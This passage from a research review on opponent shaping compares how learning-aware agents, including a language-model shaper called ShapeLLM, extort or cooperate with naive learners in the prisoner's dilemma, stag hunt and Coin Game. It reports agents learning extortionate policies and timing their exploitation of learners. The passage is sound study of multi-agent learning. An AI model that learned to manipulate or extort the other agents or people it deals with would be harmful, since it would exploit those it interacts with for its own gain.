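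Both players used the standard learner settings in the control where one naive learner saw extra counts, so it doesn't test whether the shaper's different settings contribute to the gap. A better control would give a naive learner the shaper's learning rate, clipping range and update schedule, but reward it only for its score in the current episode.

### Checks for a claim of extraction

Khan and colleagues' grid-world experiments come closest to a full set of checks, with new learners, a pre-trained control, coin counts and much longer trials. For the prisoner's dilemma, a convincing report of extraction would include:

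- The learner's score and a no-shaper baseline measured with the same payoffs, learner settings and part of the trial.
- Direct counts of all four joint outcomes.
- Scores for every episode, and a longer trial to show whether the learner recovers.
- Tests on new learners, drawn after the experimenters have fixed all the settings.
- Results for several learner step sizes, including small ones, to show how much of the loss comes from overshooting.
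- A control player with the shaper's practice, information and learning rate, but no reward for influencing what the other player learns.
- Results for every optimiser tried, with the spread across separately trained shapers.

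## What decides between cooperation and extraction

In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM left its learner with 0.10 points per round. In the stag hunt, the same algorithm and language model left the learner with 3.96, as much as the shaper earned. The games' different payoffs explain this reversal. The learner's speed and the length of the trial don't, although they affect how much a shaper can take. Other comparisons show that the outcome also depends on whether the other player shapes and on which opponents the shaper trained against.

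### Payoffs

In the stag hunt, the players get 4 each if both hunt stag and 1 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter gets nothing. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper, but not the learner, got 6 instead of 3 when both cooperated.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
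| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners in the stag hunt settled on hare. If the other player hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 4p and hare earns 1 + 2p, so stag earns more only when p is above one half. Two learners that both start below one half push each other towards hare. A shaper can hunt stag anyway and accept low payoffs for a few episodes until the learner's gradient favours stag. Once both hunt stag, the shaper earns the highest payoff in the game, so it can't gain more by exploiting the learner.

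The changed dilemma is a closer test because the learner's payoffs are the same as before. The learner still gains 1 by defecting in any round, so the shaper still has to reward cooperation to get any. Judging from the scores, both players cooperated in about 95% of rounds. Without its bonus, the shaper would have earned about 3.03 per round, close to the learner's 2.86. The shaper still got 4 for exploiting a cooperator, but it now got 6 for mutual cooperation. Garcia Segura and colleagues tried only this bonus. If it had raised the value of mutual cooperation to only 3.5, the shaper would probably have kept exploiting the learner, since that earned it 3.96.

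Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' scores moved the equilibrium to one where the shaper cooperates and the learner defects. Each time the shaper cooperates, it loses 1 point and the learner gains 3, so the sum rises by 2 whatever the learner does. The learner then earns 4 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. The shaper's own score is 0, which makes it the exploited side.

Garcia Segura and colleagues mention this variant only in a footnote and give no scores for it. A shaper that took the learner's updates into account should still achieve a higher joint score, because the sum is 6 when both cooperate and 4 when only the shaper does. But to get the learner to cooperate, it would have to punish defection, and each punishment lowers the sum by 2 in that round. Rewarding a shaper for the joint score therefore weakens its immediate reason to reciprocate.

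In a zero-sum game there is no joint gain to share, so any success by the shaper is extraction. The stag hunt is at the other extreme, since both players have the same favorite outcome. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma allows equal cooperation, unequal gain and extraction, so which one occurs must depend on something other than the payoffs.

### Two shapers in the same game

The result depends on the partner even when the payoffs stay the same. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to −3, LOLA scored −1.28 against a naive learner, but Foerster and colleagues found that two LOLA agents scored −1.04 each. M-FOS scored −0.51 against a naive learner, but Lu and colleagues reported −1.01 each for two M-FOS agents. Both pairs of shapers came close to full cooperation.

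LOLA earned more with another LOLA agent than with a naive learner, but M-FOS earned half a point less per round with another M-FOS agent than with a naive learner. An M-FOS agent that could choose its partners would therefore choose naive learners.

Mutual shaping doesn't guarantee a good result, since two LOLA agents crash in chicken. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the M-FOS result came from a training schedule in which Lu and colleagues started M-FOS against naive opponents and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. Meulemans and colleagues suggest why the naive opponents had to come first.

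### A policy gradient for shaping

Meulemans and colleagues used COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients) in the river-cleaning game CleanUp-lite. The method accounts for batched updates, which earlier methods handled badly. A naive learner usually plays a batch of B games in parallel and averages over them when it updates. A single move by the shaper therefore has only about 1/B of the influence on that update, but the updated learner then plays in all B games.

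COALA-PG gives each move in a game this weight:

(1/B) × (the shaper's remaining reward in that game, in this episode) + (1/B) × (the shaper's reward in all B games, in all later episodes)

As in an ordinary policy gradient, the update multiplies the gradient of each move's log-probability by the move's weight and sums the results over all moves and games. The weight has two parts, the first for the move's effect on the current episode and the second for its effect through the learner's update. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this gives the true gradient of the shaper's expected score over the trial. Computing it requires no second derivatives and no access to the learner's policy.

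The corresponding rule for M-FOS, reconstructed from its public code, lacks the factor 1/B on the first part, so with B = 16 parallel games it gives the current episode 16 times too much weight. The immediate gain from defecting then outweighs the later gain from teaching the learner to cooperate. A second comparison method credits each move only with later rewards in the same game, so it misses the move's effect on the other 15 games.

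The agents played a prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to each of the usual payoffs, so mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection paid 0. Each trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds. Against naive learners, COALA-PG earned considerably more than the other methods. Early in the trial, its agent got the learner to defect less often, then exploited its cooperation towards the end. The agent trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start. M-FOS had done well in Lu and colleagues' version of the dilemma, but that version calculated the scores exactly from tables of probabilities.

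### How extortion can turn into cooperation

To find out why shapers cooperate with each other, Meulemans and colleagues went back to using exact gradients and policies defined by five probabilities. Each learning-aware agent changed its policy only between trials.

The agents first trained against naive learners only. Over 32 runs, they learned to extort, even when they started out always defecting. Press and Dyson's formula for extortionate policies fitted the learned policies well, but not random ones.

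When the extortioners were then paired with each other, both became cooperative. Although they are called "learning-aware", neither agent changes its policy during a trial, so neither sees the other learn. Each follows an ordinary gradient against the other's current policy, and because that policy is extortionate, the best reply is to cooperate.

The illustrative two-probability model shows how this works and where it could fail. Suppose two identical extortioners cooperate with probability a after the other cooperates and with probability b = 0 after it defects. Both have a reciprocity gap above 1/2, so small gradient steps raise a and b for both players. The push on a divided by the push on b is b/(1 − a), and it follows that

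(1 − a)² + b²

stays constant as the policies change. If a reaches 1, both players cooperate in every round. But b rises too, which narrows the gap, and the players stop improving if the gap falls to 1/2. They reach full cooperation only if a starts above about 0.65, which corresponds to an extortion factor of about 4.6. If a starts at 0.6, they stall with each player cooperating in only 24% of rounds. Meulemans and colleagues' agents have more probabilities to adjust and store them as log-odds, so these figures don't carry over exactly. Still, the model suggests that mild extortion turns into cooperation more easily than severe extortion does.

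### Why the group has to be mixed

The two stages can happen at the same time. Meulemans and colleagues also trained learning-aware agents in mixed groups of naive learners and other learning-aware agents. The gradient from games with naive learners pushed each agent from defection towards extortion, while the gradient from games with other learning-aware agents pushed it from extortion towards cooperation. Together, the two gradients produced stable cooperation.

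Groups made up only of learning-aware agents ended in mutual defection. In the five-probability version, these agents have no learning to observe, so they update exactly as naive learners do. Without naive learners in the group, their gradients don't capture how rewarding cooperation today would make another agent more cooperative later.

Mutual defection isn't an equilibrium in a mixed group. Meulemans and colleagues calculated the gradient for an agent that always defects and found that it was nonzero only for the probability of cooperating after the agent defected and the other player cooperated. The agent can improve by sometimes rewarding a naive learner's cooperation. In their runs, agents that started with about a 1% chance of cooperating learned this first. Their chance of cooperating in the opening round rose more slowly, and once it had risen, they cooperated with each other.

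Tit-for-tat isn't an equilibrium in these groups either. Agents that started with it moved to policies that taught naive learners faster, though they still cooperated fully with each other.

The results were similar when Meulemans and colleagues used recurrent networks that remembered earlier episodes. Naive learners made up 75% of the opponents, and the agents had to infer from play which kind of opponent they were facing. Agents trained with COALA-PG did so, cooperating with each other and extorting the naive learners. Without naive learners in the group, they defected. Agents trained with either of the two comparison rules defected even in a mixed group.

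In another run, one COALA-PG agent trained alongside one M-FOS agent, and each also played naive learners. They averaged 0.850 and 0.853 per round, compared with 1 for full cooperation. M-FOS agents trained with each other and with naive learners had ended up defecting, so one effective shaper was enough to get an ineffective one to cooperate.

The pattern also held in CleanUp-lite. In mixed groups, COALA-PG agents divided the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with the other methods. They also zapped each other less often than COALA-PG agents and naive learners did in the shaping experiment.

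Two shapers are on equal terms only if they learn on the same timescale. Meulemans and colleagues chose not to train COALA-PG against LOLA because the match would have been unfair. LOLA updates between episodes, as a naive learner does. A COALA-PG agent would therefore see many LOLA agents learn from scratch, but no LOLA agent would see it learn. They expected COALA-PG to extort LOLA as it extorts naive learners.

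### The same explanation applied to LOLA

LOLA agents cooperate with each other even when the group contains no naive learners. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the naive learner that each agent simulates when computing its update. The simulated learner starts from the other LOLA agent's current policy, and after one or two steps it still plays much like that agent, which is itself trying to extort. The same update therefore pushes each agent towards both extortion and cooperation.

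If this explanation is right, only the pull towards extortion should remain when LOLA simulates many steps, because the simulated learner moves far from the other agent's real policy. Meulemans and colleagues tested this with up to 20 steps, over 64 runs. (The look-ahead rate is a separate setting that determines the size of each step.) Pairs of LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead but scored poorly when they looked many steps ahead.

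To check whether the low scores meant that the agents had simply learned to defect, Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy trained with 20 steps of look-ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the frozen policy was extortionate.

They then repaired the method by mixing the ordinary gradient back in. With 20 steps of look-ahead, they gave the shaping gradient 40% of the weight and the ordinary gradient 60%, and the scores improved. Looking further ahead had made LOLA better at extorting naive learners but worse at cooperating with another LOLA agent.

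### Fixed policies in place of naive learners

In the 2026 experiments of Weis and colleagues, no opponent had to update its weights within a trial. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn five-number policy. The agents could infer which kind of opponent they faced only from the moves of the current game. Agents trained with PPI and agents trained with A2C both converged to cooperation, over ten runs each.

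The frozen-agent experiment showed that training against fixed policies teaches an agent to adapt during a game, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. Each learning agent therefore acts as the naive learner for the other, and mutual extortion leads them to cooperate, as it did in Meulemans and colleagues' experiments.

Weis and colleagues ran two further tests, each removing one part of the original setup. In the first, the learning agents trained only against each other, with no fixed policies in the pool. In the second, the pool stayed mixed, but each agent received a label at the start of the game that gave the opponent's five probabilities if it was a fixed policy, or identified it as a learning agent. Each change led to mutual defection.

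The first result matches the failure of unmixed groups. The second is more surprising, because extra information made both players worse off. Weis and colleagues argue that agents given a label don't need to infer anything from the play, so they don't develop the adaptive habit that makes them shapeable. A label also lets an agent learn separate ways of playing against fixed policies and learning agents. The way it plays against learning agents develops only in games between learning agents, which had ended in defection.

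### What the shaper's training assumes

Three related methods from 2024 produce shapers that cooperate with each other without simulating the opponent's learning steps. They differ in what they assume about how the opponent responds.

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the opponent always plays its best reply. Its method, BRS, trains a second network, called the detective, to approximate that reply. In the Coin Game, the detective simulates short continuations of the game to see how the agent would react to each of the detective's possible moves, then chooses one. The agent improves its score by following the gradient through the detective's response, so this is again the Stackelberg problem, with the detective as follower.

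On its own, this training leads to extortion. With exact payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, BRS learned an extortionate policy. With sampled play in a six-round game, it learned to defect in the first round and then copy the other player's last move. The first defection helps the agent because a perfectly rational opponent doesn't punish it. If the agent plays ordinary tit-for-tat, the opponent cooperates for five rounds and defects in the last, so the agent totals −8 and the opponent −5. If the agent defects first, the opponent's best plan is the same, but each player totals −7.

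Aghajohari and colleagues then added a second term to the update, which trains the agent in games against itself. They proved that in a symmetric game this term is equivalent to training both players on the sum of their rewards. With it, BRS learned ordinary tit-for-tat. This is the clearest evidence that the shaper's training can determine the outcome, because the game and the assumed opponent stayed the same.

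The difference carried over to the Coin Game. Without self-play, BRS exploited both an opponent that always cooperated and a tree-search program that approximated the best reply, and it didn't cooperate with itself. With self-play, it cooperated with all three. The joint reward didn't leave the agent open to exploitation, a risk raised in a footnote to ShapeLLM, because BRS still trained against a detective that would exploit any failure to retaliate.

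Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, make a weaker assumption. In their method, the opponent doesn't have to find its best reply. It only has to favor moves that it expects to pay well. If Q(s, b) is the total reward the opponent expects after making move b in situation s, then LOQA assumes

probability of move b = exp Q(s, b) / (sum of exp Q(s, b′) over all possible moves b′)

The shaper can change these expected rewards through its own play. If it defects more often after the opponent defects, defecting becomes less valuable to the opponent, which should then defect less. Aghajohari and colleagues acknowledge that LOQA can't shape an opponent whose behavior doesn't follow its expected rewards. A naive policy-gradient learner follows them only loosely, since it moves towards actions with higher expected reward one step at a time.

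The table gives average rewards per step in the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid. POLA is the repaired version of LOLA that doesn't depend on how a program stores its policies.

| Agent | Playing a copy of itself | Playing an opponent that always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRS with self-play | 0.33 | −0.11 |
| LOQA | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| POLA | 0.23 | −0.03 |
| Always cooperates | 0.34 to 0.35 | −0.31 |

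All three trained agents resisted the defector much better than an unconditional cooperator did. POLA's average covers agents that behaved differently depending on the random seed. In the BRS experiments, two of six POLA agents exploited unconditional cooperators and failed to cooperate with themselves, while the other four were more cooperative and easier to exploit.

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) kept LOQA's assumption and added a second, that the opponent is learning to maximize its own reward. From these two assumptions they derived the update that Piche and colleagues later applied to language models. They proved that, under a condition on how the policies are parameterized, LOLA's shaping term can also be written as a product of the two players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives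 a version for more than two players, summing one such product for each other player.

In the Coin Game, Advantage Alignment agents performed much like LOQA agents. They cooperated with themselves and with an unconditional cooperator, and an opponent that always defected couldn't exploit them.

Cooperating with an unconditional cooperator is generous, because an agent could earn more by taking that player's coins. But these agents had trained with others that used the same method and punished theft, so their cooperation in the test was a habit formed with partners that could retaliate. They had no chance to learn that some partners don't retaliate, whereas M-FOS, Shaper and ShapeLLM learned this by training against naive learners.

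In the Coin Game tests of these three methods, no opponent kept updating its weights. The closest evidence comes from Piche and colleagues, whose frozen Advantage Alignment agent taught a new naive learner to cooperate, but that agent had never been trained to exploit one.

### The learner that stays naive

Meulemans and colleagues treat extortion as a step toward cooperation, and their experiments support this for agents that can extort. In their procedure, a naive learner in the same group starts each trial from stored parameters, learns until the trial ends and is then discarded. It supplies the pressure that leads the other agents to cooperate, but doesn't become a cooperating agent itself.

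Whether a naive learner shares in the benefit seems to depend on whether the shaper can tell its partners apart. A shaper that can't must use the same policy with a naive learner as with a copy of itself. Two copies of a five-number policy cooperate in every round only if the policy always cooperates in the opening round and after mutual cooperation. If the shaper's policy does this, a naive learner that has come to always cooperate also gets full cooperation, and both players earn the same.

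Naive learners lose that protection when the agents have enough memory to recognize them. The recurrent COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other but extorted the naive learners in the same population. They also timed their exploitation much as M-FOS did when it pushed a learner below its guaranteed payoff.

Even so, the CleanUp-lite results showed that a more effective shaper doesn't always leave the learner with less. A fixed policy also can't hold a fully adapted learner below the payoff it can guarantee itself. These limits come from the game and from the shaper's need for the learner to cooperate, and they don't get stronger as shapers get better at cooperating with each other.

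Weis and colleagues' results suggest that cooperative agents can be trained without naive learners to extort, since random fixed policies served the same purpose. Using those policies means that no naive learner is extorted during training. The results don't show how the finished agents would treat a learner that updates its weights between games, because agents that cooperate with one another could still extort it.
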